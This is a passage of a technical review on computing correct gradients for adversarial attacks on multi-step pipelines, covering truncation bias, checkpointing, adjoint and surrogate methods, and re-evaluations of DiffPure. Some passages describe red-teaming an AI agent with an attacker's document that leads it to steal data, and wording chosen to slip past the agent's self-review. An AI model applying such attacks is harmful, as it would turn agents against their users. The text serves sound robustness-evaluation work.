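| 11 | −0.06 | 94% | $d = -1$ | +0.96 |
| 20 | −0.64 | 34% | $d = -1$ | +0.96 |
| 40 (full) | −0.96 | 0% | $d = -1$ | +0.96 |

With any window up to 10 steps, the gradient has the wrong sign, so the attack finds the worst possible perturbation for its purpose. With an 11-step window, the sign is right and the attack finds the best one, even though the gradient is still missing 94% of its value.

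Similar gradients from neighbouring windows are weak evidence of convergence. When an evaluator lengthens the window from 2 steps to 3, the gradient changes by less than 1% because the terms in the sum are passing through zero before turning negative. Doubling the window repeatedly is a better test because it shows the gradient falling from 0.93 at 2 steps to 0.84 at 4, 0.28 at 8 and −0.44 at 16.

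Measuring the backward signal doesn't reveal the problem either. The signal fades steadily, by a factor of about 0.9 per step, so the $\rho^k$ rule predicts a loss of about 35% at 10 steps. The actual loss is 105%, enough to reverse the gradient's sign, because the rule ignores cancellation between contributions. The geometric bound of Aicher and colleagues still holds, but it limits only the absolute error, which can exceed the full gradient when cancellation has made that gradient small. The bound guarantees the correct sign only for windows of 23 steps or more.

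If the lost gradient is below 100%, truncation has not reversed the gradient as a whole, because two vectors more than 90 degrees apart always differ by more than the length of either one. Every median lost gradient that Merin measured on looped language models is below 100%, so for a typical text those truncated weight gradients still point in a broadly correct direction.

Individual coordinates of the truncated gradient can still have the wrong sign. Let $w$ be the share of the full gradient's total absolute value in these coordinates. For a small perturbation, a sign-based step using the truncated gradient increases the loss by $1 - 2w$ times as much as one using the full gradient. At $w = 10\%$ the attack achieves 80% of the full increase, at 50% it gains nothing, and above 50% it lowers the loss. A partial reversal with $w$ below 50% may be harder to notice than a complete one, because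 the loss still rises during the attack.

### Influence balancing

Tallec and Ollivier built a training problem with the same kind of conflict, using a row of 23 cells. At every step, each cell keeps half its value and adds half the value of its right-hand neighbour. The 10 leftmost cells also receive a number $\theta$, and the other 13 receive $-\theta$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to bring the leftmost cell's value to 1.

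Raising $\theta$ at first raises the leftmost cell's value, because only the contributions from nearby cells have arrived. In the long run it lowers that value by 6 for each unit of $\theta$, because the negative inputs outnumber the positive ones. Truncated backpropagation diverged with 10-step segments and even with 100-step segments, although a signal needs only 23 steps to cross the row. It converged with 200-step segments. According to the paper, a lower learning rate would not have prevented the divergence, because the estimated gradient had the wrong sign.

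The failure at 100 steps comes from having a loss at every step. The gradient of a loss soon after a cut passes back through only a few steps, so it contains only the early, positive effect. If the leftmost cell's error stays roughly constant, the derivatives over a segment of $L$ steps add up to about $658 - 6L$ for segments of 100 steps or more, which is still positive at 100 steps and becomes negative at about 110. An attack with a single loss at the end avoids this averaging, but it would still need a window of about 40 steps to get the right sign. An evaluator therefore can't choose the window based only on how long the perturbation takes to reach the output.

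### Random windows

Tallec and Ollivier remove the bias by cutting the backward pass at random places. At each step, their method cuts the signal with probability $c$ and otherwise multiplies it by $1/(1-c)$. This keeps the signal at its correct size on average, so the average of the resulting gradients equals the full gradient. With segments averaging about 16 steps, the method converged on the row of cells in all five runs.

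Random cuts increase the variance of the gradient estimate. If $c$ is always 1/16, a contribution from 40 steps back survives in only 7.6% of draws and is then weighted 13 times. Tallec and Ollivier reduce this problem by making a cut less likely the longer the current segment has run, but their method still converged more slowly on the row of cells than fixed segments of 200 steps. It gave a small improvement over fixed segments of 50 steps on a standard test of predicting English text character by character, from 1.43 to 1.40 bits per character.

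Random windows cause a further problem for sign-based attacks. In the two-part pipeline, a cutting probability of 0.1 gives windows of about 10 steps on average. The reweighted gradient has exactly the right mean, −0.96, but its standard deviation is about 2.5 and 52% of individual draws are positive. If PGD takes the sign of each draw separately, it moves in the wrong direction slightly more often than not.

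The attacker has to average the draws before taking the sign. It takes about 26 draws to put the average two standard errors away from zero, which means roughly 260 backward steps per iteration, compared with 40 for the full gradient. Random windows don't reduce peak memory in this example either, because 1.6% of draws run through all 40 steps. For a pipeline of this length, the full gradient is the better choice.

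### Why short horizons favour small steps

In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied a related error in automatic learning-rate tuning. Here the pipeline is a training run, and the learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights. Measuring the loss at the end of a full run takes a lot of compute, so researchers often tune the learning rate to minimise the loss after a much shorter run, for example 100 updates.

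The paper first analyses a noisy quadratic, a bowl-shaped loss that is steep in some directions and shallow in others, and whose lowest point jumps about randomly from one update to the next. Take one direction with curvature $h$, and let the lowest point have mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. An update with learning rate $\alpha$, without momentum, changes the mean $m$ and variance $V$ of the weight as follows:

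$$m \leftarrow (1 - \alpha h)\,m, \qquad V \leftarrow (1-\alpha h)^2\,V + \alpha^2 h^2 \sigma^2$$

In steep directions, the weight soon nears the minimum, and most of the remaining loss comes from noise, which a smaller learning rate reduces immediately. In shallow directions, the weight still has far to go, and a small learning rate makes little progress. With curvature $h = 0.01$, 250 updates at a learning rate of 1 reduce the mean weight to 8% of its starting value, compared with 78% at a learning rate of 0.1. A short horizon therefore favors a learning rate that is too small, because the noise falls right away and most of the harm from slow progress appears after the horizon ends.

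Wu and colleagues tested this in a problem with 1,000 directions. A schedule of learning rates and momentum optimised to minimise the loss after 250 updates reached 4.25. A schedule that always minimised the loss after the next update ended at 63.86, worse than the 42.19 from the best constant settings. The bias requires both noise and unequal curvature. When the researchers removed the noise, optimising one update ahead worked as well as optimising 250 ahead.

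They then tuned the initial learning rate and decay rate for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, using horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 updates. Schedules tuned for short horizons generally did better early on but fell behind later. After 20,000 updates, the training loss under the 100-update schedule was more than a thousand times the loss under the 20,000-update schedule. The differences in classification errors were less drastic, but the network trained with the 100-update schedule was still severely undertrained.

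The direction of the bias depends on the set-up. In another experiment, the researchers adjusted the learning rate during training by looking 5 updates ahead, and it quickly became very small. When they removed the randomness by using the same batch of data throughout each lookahead, the learning rate became so large that training was unstable. An evaluator who suspects a short-horizon error therefore can't correct for it by assuming that the bias is always in the same direction.

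### A missing path and a wrong loss

Wu and colleagues computed exact gradients of the short-run loss, but their learning rates were poor because that loss was the wrong one to minimize. This fault is different from truncation, although both can come from trying to save memory or time.

- A *missing path* leaves terms out of the derivative of the final loss, $L(s_T)$. The attack ignores some of the perturbation's effects, usually those at early steps.
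- A *wrong loss* replaces $L(s_T)$ with the loss at an earlier state, $L(s_m)$. The derivative may be complete, but the attack ignores what the remaining steps do to the state.

If a red team is testing whether an attack can make an AI agent steal data, maximising the probability of a suspicious first tool call is the wrong loss. The agent might make that call and then notice the problem, while a perturbation that leaves the first call looking normal might lead the agent to complete the theft.

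In the two-part pipeline, both faults give the same gradient because all the steps are identical. Stopping the run after 10 steps and differentiating through all of them gives 0.04, and so does completing the run and differentiating through only the last 10 steps. The faults need different repairs, however, because computing the full gradient restores a missing path but doesn't correct a wrong loss.

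The faults also give different results when an evaluator checks the gradient by changing $d$ slightly and rerunning the pipeline. If a path is missing, the measured change in the final loss disagrees with the gradient's prediction. A wrong loss goes undetected if the evaluator measures the same early loss, because prediction and measurement then agree. The check therefore has to use the output of the complete pipeline.

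Better optimisation can make a wrong loss more harmful. Wu and colleagues note that a poor tuning method may leave the learning rate at a good value by accident, in which case a better method would make training worse. Similarly, extra iterations or restarts can move an attack closer to a perturbation that works only on the early loss.

Work on learned optimisers shows that correcting the gradient does not correct the loss. A learned optimiser is a small network that computes the weight updates for another network. Researchers often train it with persistent evolution strategies, which estimates gradients without a backward pass. This method adds random noise to the optimiser's parameters in each short segment of a run and attributes the resulting change in loss to all the noise added since the run began. *Celo2* (2026) explains that the estimates would otherwise be biased, because they would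 leave out how a change in the parameters affects the rest of the run.

The method removes the bias from cutting a run into segments, but Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, found that training still favoured short runs. Every run started from scratch, so early updates took up a disproportionate share of training. They instead started many runs from saved later states. Doing this aggressively made gradients noisier and training unstable, so they also had the learned optimiser imitate an established one at first. The resulting optimisers performed substantially better on long runs.

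### Longer windows and different data

A longer window can increase the error. In the two-part pipeline, the lost gradient rises from 173% with one step to 198% with three.

Evidence from larger systems is weaker. In *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) tuned two learning rates for a program that learns by trial and error which of several options gives the highest reward. They compared truncated gradients with a precise numerical estimate of the true gradient at 25 settings. The error generally fell as the window grew towards the full 79 updates. They suggest that it may sometimes grow with the window, but the error bars for several windows overlapped, so the results are also compatible with a steady fall. Comparing only the gradients' directions gave similar results. Longer windows also made the estimates much noisier.

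Two other faults complicate this experiment. Shortening the window also changed the loss, which averaged rewards only over the updates inside the window. The simplest estimator ignored how the learning rates affected which options the program tried, so it was biased even with the longest window.

Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, describe a case in which going further back makes the derivative worse. They study procedures that repeat a step until the state settles, and they judge the derivative against a different target, the derivative of the settled state. Early states are far from the settled one, so their local derivatives can be misleading. The error can therefore fall and then rise as the backward pass moves towards the start, and leaving out the early steps helps.

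An attacker usually wants the derivative of the deployed system's output after its fixed number of steps. The full backward pass gives that derivative exactly, whether or not the state has settled, so the result of Mehmood and colleagues doesn't justify a short window in an ordinary attack.

The harm from a short window also depends on the data. In *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato (2021) tuned learning rate, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) by differentiating through training. One version differentiated the current loss through only the previous 5 updates, which combines a short window with an early loss. Another differentiated through the whole run.

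The full version reduced the average test error by 38% to 53% on three small numerical data sets, in runs of 200 updates. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, both versions reached an average loss of 0.45 in runs of 1,000 updates. Clarke and colleagues speculate that the simpler problems resemble the noisy quadratic, and that on Fashion-MNIST the tuning gets stuck in similarly good solutions with either window.

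The full gradient can also give worse results if computing it leaves too little compute for the search. On one of the numerical data sets, Clarke and colleagues extended the runs to 4,000 updates and adjusted the settings only 30 times using the full version, because each adjustment required a complete run. The average test error was 5.2, compared with 0.93 for the 5-update version, which made about 400 adjustments during a single run. The full version did worse despite using about 30 times as much computation. An attacker with fixed compute must similarly choose between accurate gradients and many iterations, but extra iterations help only if the truncated gradient points in a broadly useful direction.

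Raghu, Lorraine and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training* that short windows were not a significant concern when they adjusted how a network is first trained on general data to improve its performance after fine-tuning on a specific task. In tests on heart recordings, their results changed little with the number of fine-tuning steps they differentiated through, provided there was at least one.

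Raghu and colleagues' results may differ from Wu and colleagues' because of the variables they tuned, which were the weights of training tasks and the way their method altered the training data. A task that is useful for fine-tuning probably helps both early and late, whereas a smaller learning rate reduces noise at first but slows progress later.

### Pipelines where a reversal is likely

These results suggest which pipelines an evaluator should worry about, but only by inference, because the experiments concern training and attack studies have not tested the predictions.

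A truncated gradient can point opposite to the full gradient only if the perturbation enters the pipeline both inside the truncation window and before it. If the perturbation enters only at the start, as in DiffPure, truncation makes the gradient zero. Using the wrong loss can still reverse the gradient in such a pipeline, because a change that raises the loss halfway through may lower it by the end.

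Delayed effects are one source of risk, particularly when part of the state changes slowly. For example, an agent might reread an attacker's document at every step and keep notes. A blunt instruction in the document may have the strongest effect on the last few actions. But early in the run, the same instruction may lead the agent to note that the document is suspicious, and that note makes every later action safer. A gradient through only the last few steps would favour blunt wording, while the full gradient might favour subtler wording.

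Steps that correct earlier errors create a similar conflict. A purifier may remove a large, obvious change but leave a small one, and an agent may review its plan before acting. An attack that measures its loss before the correction will tend to choose changes that the correction removes. A truncated gradient can also mislead the attack if the perturbation enters again after the correction, because a short window then includes only the uncorrected effect.

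The third risk comes from early choices whose benefits appear late, such as a high learning rate in the noisy quadratic. Attacks on training data may work the same way, since a poisoned example can have little immediate effect and still change how the rest of the run goes.

A reversal seems less likely in looped models whose state settles, because their last loops probably contribute gradients that point in similar directions. Merin's figures fit this, but only for weight gradients on ordinary text.

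An evaluator can test for a reversal by running Merin's procedure on a few inputs and also comparing the direction of each window's gradient with that of the full gradient. For a sign-based attack, the comparison should include $w$, the share of the gradient in coordinates with the wrong sign.

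## Computing the whole gradient within memory limits

If every step of a pipeline is differentiable, an evaluator can usually compute the full gradient with checkpointing, however long the pipeline is. Checkpointing needs more computation than ordinary automatic differentiation but far less memory. Two common substitutes, the adjoint method and the surrogate process, also save memory but return a different gradient. Faulty checkpointing code also returns a different gradient, without any warning, and Kassis and colleagues found faults in all the earlier implementations for diffusion purifiers.

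### Why memory grows with the number of steps

Backpropagating through step $t$ requires the derivative $\partial f_t/\partial s_t$, which depends on the values that passed through the step unless the step is linear. Software therefore stores the output of every layer in a step until the backward pass reaches that step. Because the backward pass starts only after the last step finishes, the outputs of all $T$ steps are in memory at once. If the layers of one step produce $A$ bytes, the pipeline needs about $TA$ bytes.

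The state passed from one step to the next takes up little memory. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, or about 12 kilobytes, while the denoising network has tens of layers with much larger outputs. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, at most 20 denoising steps fit into 40 GB, or roughly 2 GB per step. At that rate, 100 steps would need 200 GB.

### Checkpointing step by step

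Checkpointing saves the small states and rebuilds the large layer outputs when the backward pass needs them:

1. Run the pipeline forward with gradient recording switched off. Save every state, along with the random numbers drawn at each step or a seed that regenerates them.
2. Switch recording on, compute the loss from $s_T$, and differentiate it to get $b_T$.
3. Load $s_{T-1}$ and the random numbers for the last step, and run that step again.
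4. Multiply the recomputed state by $b_T$ element by element and add up the products. Differentiate this sum with respect to $s_{T-1}$ and, if the perturbation enters at this step, with respect to $d$. Treat $b_T$ as a constant.
5. The derivative with respect to $s_{T-1}$ is the next backward signal, $b_{T-1}$. The derivative with respect to $d$ is this step's term in the full gradient, so add it to a running total.
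6. Delete the recorded layer outputs, move back one step and repeat. After reaching $s_0$, add $b_0\,\partial s_0/\partial d$.

The sum in the fourth instruction is a way to make standard software apply the chain rule to one step:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s_t}\big\langle b_{t+1},\, f_t(s_t, d)\big\rangle = b_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial s_t} = b_t$$

For DiffPure, the running total stays at zero until the end. The starting state is $s_0 = \sqrt{\alpha}\,(x+d) + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is noise and $\alpha$ sets how much of the image remains, so the full gradient is $\sqrt{\alpha}\,b_0$.

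The first instruction cuts the gradient at every state, just as a truncated attack cuts it at one. The later instructions restore the connections one at a time. Stopping the loop after $k$ steps gives a truncated gradient with a window of $k$.

When the states are large, as in fine-tuning, where each state is a full set of weights, an evaluator can save only every $m$-th state and recompute $m$ steps at a time. Peak memory is then about $mA + TS/m$, where $S$ is the size of one state, and it is lowest near $m = \sqrt{TS/A}$. The extra computation is about one forward pass for any $m$. For an image purifier, $A$ is thousands of times larger than $S$, so it is best to save every state.

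### What 100 steps cost

With the network's weights frozen, a backward pass through one step takes roughly as long as a forward pass. An ordinary gradient through 100 steps therefore takes about as long as 200 forward runs of the denoising network. Checkpointing recomputes each step once, which raises the total to about 300. An attack on one image with 100 iterations and 10 EOT samples per iteration then takes the equivalent of about 300,000 runs instead of 200,000.

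In return, memory for layer outputs falls from 200 GB to 2 GB. The saved states and noise add about 2.5 MB per copy of a CIFAR-10 image, or a little over 300 MB for 128 copies.

The measured slowdown can exceed this 50% estimate. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, timed checkpointing on an energy-based purifier, which repeatedly nudges an image towards lower values of a learned function and adds noise. Checkpointing took about twice as long as ordinary differentiation. But its memory use stayed constant up to 1,500 steps, while ordinary differentiation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps on a 16 GB graphics processor.

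MEFA follows the procedure above and moves the saved states and noise to main memory, so the graphics processor holds the layer outputs of only one step at a time. Du and colleagues checked that MEFA's gradient agreed with the one from ordinary differentiation to within about $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ on pipelines short enough for both methods.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) had earlier used much the same segment-wise method. It saves the states from both the noising and denoising stages, then rebuilds one segment of the chain, passes the gradient back through it, frees the memory and moves to the next segment. With batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, memory use was almost constant up to 1,000 steps, while code that recorded the whole chain at once could not reach 30 steps.

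Du and colleagues object that DiffAttack is not a full-gradient attack. Its segment-wise method applies the chain rule exactly, but DiffAttack departs from the full gradient of the classification loss in two ways. It adds a second loss that pushes the denoised states away from the corresponding noised ones, which changes the attack's objective, and it uses the adjoint method for purifiers defined as continuous processes, such as DiffPure.

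Even an exact gradient may not improve an attack. Each step of the energy-based purifier subtracts a gradient, so differentiating the step requires second derivatives. The original network used leaky ReLU, a function made of two straight lines, whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere. The exact derivative of each step is therefore the identity, which makes the full-gradient attack the same as BPDA with an identity function. Du and colleagues instead trained a version with a smooth function in place of leaky ReLU and attacked that version successfully. The original network still classified 53.5% of images correctly under BPDA, and its true robustness remains unclear.

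### The adjoint method

Some pipelines are numerical solutions of a differential equation, $ds/dt = F(s, t)$. DiffPure is one, with added noise. For such a pipeline, the backward signal obeys an equation of its own:

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\,b\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}$$

The adjoint method solves this second equation from the end of the process to the beginning. $\partial F/\partial s$ depends on the state, so the method also solves the first equation backwards to recover the states instead of saving them. If both equations were solved without error, the result would be the exact gradient of the continuous process.

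In practice, a solver takes finite steps, and stepping backwards does not exactly undo stepping forwards. For example, if the simplest solver is applied to $ds/dt = -s$ with a step of 0.1, a forward step multiplies the state by 0.9 and a backward step multiplies it by 1.1, so a round trip leaves 99% of the original state. After 100 steps in each direction, only 37% remains. Steps of 0.01 over the same time span leave 90%. In this example the error does not affect the gradient, because the derivative of $F$ is the same everywhere. In a neural network the derivative varies with the state, so the method evaluates it at the wrong states.

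Even with accurate states, the adjoint method approximates the derivative of the continuous process, but an attacker needs the derivative of the particular finite steps that the deployed system runs.

The clearest test of what this costs involves SODEF, a defence introduced in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021). SODEF passes an image classifier's internal features through a differential equation designed to draw slightly perturbed features back to a stable point. The process is short enough for direct backpropagation, and it has none of the randomness that complicates tests of diffusion purifiers. *Robust Evaluation* compares these results on CIFAR-10, all under the standard attack suite AutoAttack:

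| System and gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier without SODEF | 53.69% |
| SODEF, adjoint method | 57.76% |
| SODEF, direct backpropagation | 49.28% |

With the adjoint method, SODEF appears to add 4 points of robustness. With the exact gradient, it removes more than 4.

The adjoint method may not explain the whole 8.5-point gap, because SODEF's creators reported the 57.76% figure, while the other evaluators obtained 49.28% in their own run. Croce and colleagues found another reason to distrust the original evaluation, which also tested SODEF on perturbations made for the plain classifier. AutoAttack returns an image unchanged when it fails, so most images in that test carried no perturbation. Using an attack that always returns its best attempt, Croce and colleagues lowered SODEF's accuracy in this transfer test from 60.9% to 52.2%, compared with 53.9% for the plain classifier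 on the same 1,000 images. They too found that SODEF made the classifier slightly weaker, although their attack never differentiated through the differential equation.

Solvers that choose their own step size can also make a network look more robust than it is. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) tested two such networks that had held up well against PGD. Both were vulnerable to an attack with a different loss function and to one that estimates gradients from outputs alone. The paper attributes PGD's failure to the adaptive solver, so an evaluator who finds such a solver in a pipeline should also try both kinds of attack.

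### The surrogate process

The surrogate process works because a diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in many short steps or a few long ones. The attacker computes gradients through a copy that uses the few long steps, then tests the resulting image on the real defence.

The surrogate gradient leaves out no paths, but it is the gradient of a different pipeline. How much this weakens an attack depends on how similarly the two pipelines respond to a perturbation. In *Robust Evaluation*, attacks generally became slightly stronger as the surrogate got longer, though at a high noise level adding steps sometimes made them weaker.

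On DiffPure, the surrogate comes much closer to the exact gradient than the adjoint method does. Under a majority vote over 10 purified copies, Kassis and colleagues found that attacks using the surrogate left accuracy about 4 points higher than attacks using exact gradients. Du and colleagues found a gap of about 8 points, but their two runs may have tested slightly different defences, since accuracy before the attack was 87% in the surrogate run and 93% in the exact-gradient run. Their attack using the adjoint method lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

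The table extends the 100-step estimate to all four methods. The last column gives the times Du and colleagues measured for attacking one image protected by DiffPure, though they may have used different settings from the estimate.

| Method | Pipeline it differentiates | Memory | Network runs per gradient | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary differentiation | The deployed one | 200 GB | 200 | Not measured |
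| Checkpointing | The deployed one | 2 GB | 300 | 18 minutes |
| Adjoint method | The continuous process behind it | 2 GB | About 300 | 23 minutes |
| Surrogate, 10 steps | A shorter one | 20 GB | 20 | 4 minutes |

The adjoint method has no advantage over checkpointing here. The surrogate is several times faster, which makes it useful for early experiments, but it needs more memory than checkpointing unless the evaluator checkpoints it too.

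### Faults in code meant to be exact

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the second run of each step repeats the first. Kassis and colleagues test this by comparing every recomputed state with the saved one and requiring an exact match. They also measured the effect of individual faults, mostly on a single CIFAR-10 image, by comparing the gradients with and without each fault corrected. The relative error they report is the size of the difference between the two gradients divided by the size of the corrected one, so it can exceed 100%. Because most of these measurements come from one image, they show that a fault can ruin a gradient but not how often this happens.

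A denoising network takes the current time as an input, so the backward pass must use the same times as the forward pass. The library torchsde, which many diffusion purifiers use, converts the starting time to its own number format before counting down. If the checkpointing code counts down in ordinary floating-point numbers, rounding makes its times drift from torchsde's, and the backward pass differentiates the network at slightly wrong times. The gradient's relative error exceeded 90% from about 30 steps and reached 100% at 100 steps, DiffPure's usual length.

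The relative error alone does not establish Kassis and colleagues' conclusion that the faulty gradient was nearly perpendicular to the correct one, since a gradient of the correct length with an error of 100% would be only 60 degrees off. They also infer that several earlier attacks relied on torchsde, but do not show it. An evaluator can detect the fault by logging the times the network receives in both passes and checking whether they are identical.

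Rerunning a step with new random noise can produce a different derivative. This hardly matters in DiffPure, because each step adds its noise after the network has processed the saved state, and the noise drops out of the derivative. In a guided purifier, the correction may depend on random numbers, and the gradient then mixes derivatives from different runs. Comparing saved and recomputed states reveals the problem, but for DiffPure this check also flags a mismatch when the gradient is correct.

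The graphics processor's software may cause a related fault by using a different algorithm when it repeats a calculation. On DiffPure this caused a relative error of 0.007%, which disappeared when Kassis and colleagues forced the software to use the same algorithm each time. Such a small error matters only for coordinates where the gradient is so close to zero that its sign could flip.

Simple checkpointing code leaves out the gradient paths through GDMP's guidance. To include them, the code must collect the derivative with respect to the input image at every step and enable second derivatives. Without these changes, the gradient's relative error on GDMP exceeded 10,000 after 36 steps. On CIFAR-10, GDMP runs four 36-step rounds in a row.

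An error that large means the faulty gradient was about 10,000 times longer than the correct one, so the missing paths must almost cancel the ones the code kept. Sign-based PGD ignores the gradient's length, so the size of the error doesn't show how wrong the direction was. Kassis and colleagues got stronger attacks after the repair, which is better evidence that the direction was also wrong.

Comparing states cannot reveal this fault, because the forward calculation is correct both times. Comparing with ordinary differentiation on a short pipeline may also miss it if that code has second derivatives switched off too. An evaluator can have the software compute the derivative of one guided step with respect to the input image alone, holding the state fixed. If the derivative is zero or missing, the code is leaving the guidance out of the gradient. Changing the input slightly and rerunning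 the pipeline gives an independent check.

DiffHammer, an earlier attack on diffusion purifiers, uses the surrogate process instead of computing the full gradient, but Kassis and colleagues found that its code combines two step sizes. The forward pass runs the defence in steps of 0.01 and saves the states. The backward pass starts from those states but differentiates steps of 0.02, so the result is the gradient of neither the real process nor the surrogate. At these settings, the relative error averaged about 100% over ten repetitions.

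A correct surrogate uses the long steps in both passes. An evaluator can detect a mismatch between the passes by checking whether each recomputed step lands on the next saved state, or by counting calls to the denoising network. The backward pass in exact checkpointing recomputes as many steps as the forward pass ran, while the one in DiffHammer's code recomputes half as many.

**Using too few EOT samples** leaves the average gradient correct but makes each estimate noisy, so many coordinates can have the wrong sign in any one iteration. Kassis and colleagues measured how much 20 separate estimates varied at each sample size. The spread fell sharply up to about 64 samples and little after that. Earlier attacks typically used 10 to 20. Since random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, going from 10 samples to 64 reduces it by a factor of about 2.5. Another reduction of that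 size would take about 400 samples.

Earlier attacks used few samples partly because standard tools purify the copies one after another. Kassis and colleagues process them together. On CIFAR-10, one gradient took about 17 seconds with a single copy and 53 seconds with 128, 41 times faster than running the copies in sequence. The speedup is much smaller for ImageNet's larger images, where one copy took 16 seconds and 8 took 75. Kassis and colleagues recommend 10 samples for routine work on CIFAR-10 and 64 to 128 when accuracy is critical.

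An evaluator can check whether a sample is large enough by computing the averaged gradient twice with independent noise and counting the coordinates whose signs differ. If nearly half of all coordinates differ in sign, the estimate is mostly noise, and sign-based PGD is moving almost at random.

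## Corrected gradients and the record of diffusion purification

At least eight research groups have measured how well DiffPure protects a CIFAR-10 classifier against perturbations of up to 8/255, and their robust accuracy figures range from 10% to 92%. The groups used different gradients, but many also changed the attack or the scoring rule, so only some of the comparisons show the effect of a better gradient.

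### Why purification looked safe

DiffPure adds noise to the input image, which should drown out the perturbation. A diffusion model trained only on clean images should then restore a clean image. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much erases content that the classifier needs. Developers can put a purifier in front of an existing classifier without retraining the classifier or knowing the attack in advance.

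At DiffPure's usual setting for CIFAR-10, the noisy image still carries a clear trace of an 8/255 perturbation, so the defence depends on the denoiser removing it. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, about five times the most that the perturbation can move any one value (0.063). But the perturbation can move all 3,072 values of an image in a coordinated way, while the noise moves each one independently. Along the direction of the largest allowed perturbation, the shift is about 10 standard deviations of the noise.

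A perfect denoiser mostly would. Kassis and colleagues quote a formula from earlier work for the probability that an ideal purifier turns an input $x$ into an image $z$:

$$P(z \mid x) \;\propto\; p(z)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\alpha}{2(1-\alpha)}\,\lVert z - x\rVert^2\Big)$$

Here $p(z)$ measures how common $z$ is among natural images, so the purifier almost never outputs an unnatural one, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the input remains after the noise. Suppose an attacker adds $d$ to a natural image $a$ to make the purifier produce an equally common image $b$ from another class. The purifier is more likely to output $b$ than $a$ only if $2\,d\cdot(b-a) > \lVert b-a\rVert^2$, which requires the distance between $a$ and $b$ to be less than twice the length of $d$. That allows a typical difference of at most 16/255 per pixel value, and natural images from different classes are rarely that similar.

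The argument fails if the denoiser is imperfect. A trained network only approximates the ideal one, and an attacker can search for inputs where the approximation is poor.

There were also practical reasons to expect attacks to fail, and Kang and colleagues list three: the gradient may vanish or explode over thousands of network layers, storing those layers takes too much memory, and the random noise makes each gradient different. Two attacks that need no gradients did even worse, leaving DiffPure with about 83% accuracy, compared with 70.64% under the gradient attack in the DiffPure paper. Attacks without gradients often do better when gradients are useless, but that warning sign was absent here.

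### DiffPure's accuracy under different gradients

The DiffPure paper reported the 70.64% in 2022, using the adjoint method to compute gradients and the AutoAttack suite to attack. Other kinds of purifier scored about 65% at the time. The table compares the 70.64% with later figures for the same type of classifier, WideResNet-28-10. Three rows come from Lee and Kim's 2023 study, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*.

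| Evaluation | Gradient | Attack | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's creators | Adjoint | AutoAttack | One run | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint | PGD with EOT | One run | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | AutoAttack | One run | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD with EOT | One run | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues (DiffAttack) | Adjoint | AutoAttack with a second loss | During the attack | 46.88% |
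| Liu and colleagues | Intended to be exact | AutoAttack | One run | 62.11% |
| Kassis and colleagues (DiffBreak) | Exact | AutoAttack | One run | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues, rerun of DiffAttack | Adjoint | Adaptive PGD with a second loss | Average of 50 runs | 61.57% |
| Du and colleagues (MEFA) | Exact | Adaptive PGD with EOT | Average of 50 runs | 42.75% |

Lee and Kim lowered accuracy by 27.5 points when they replaced the adjoint gradient with the surrogate in PGD with EOT. With AutoAttack, accuracy is only 7 points lower with the surrogate (63.60%) than with the adjoint gradient (70.64%), although those two figures come from different groups. Switching from AutoAttack to PGD with EOT made the attack about 4 points weaker with the adjoint gradient and 17 points stronger with the surrogate. Most of the 24-point fall from 70.64% to 46.84% therefore appeared only when both the gradient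 and the attack changed, so it can't be divided into a fixed share for each.

AutoAttack may have failed to exploit the better gradient because it was designed for systems without randomness. If an attack stops optimising an image after one misclassification, that result may have been chance, and the system may classify the same image correctly on the next run. Kang and colleagues therefore kept optimising such images. AutoAttack's method of choosing step sizes does not seem to be the weakness. Du and colleagues used exact gradients and 20 EOT samples, and got 42.75% with AutoAttack's adaptive version of PGD and 41.76% with plain PGD.

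DiffAttack changed the loss and the way it handles misclassified images, but it still used the adjoint gradient for DiffPure, so its 46.88% is not a second confirmation of the surrogate result. The test set also seems small. All nine accuracy figures for DiffPure under DiffAttack are multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 test images and a standard error of about 6 points.

Scoring also explains part of the fall. When Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack's code and purified the finished images again, accuracy was 55.49% in a single run and 61.57% when they averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 runs. They conclude that the published figure was lower because it came from results recorded during the attack.

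Kassis and colleagues' own attack left 42.75% accuracy on the same 510 images under the same 50-run rule, almost 19 points less than DiffAttack did. The two attacks differ in both gradient and loss, but the gradient probably accounts for most of the gap. Adding DiffAttack's second loss to Kassis and colleagues' attack left DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy on CIFAR-10 unchanged, which suggests that the loss matters little there once the gradient is exact. On ImageNet, a set of larger images, the added loss made the attack 9 points weaker.

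The second loss may still help an attack with a poor gradient. In tests by Du and colleagues, the adjoint attack without this loss left robust accuracy at 91.67% on 100 images, compared with 61.57% for DiffAttack. A plausible reason is that the second loss acts at intermediate steps, so its gradient has a shorter path back to the image.

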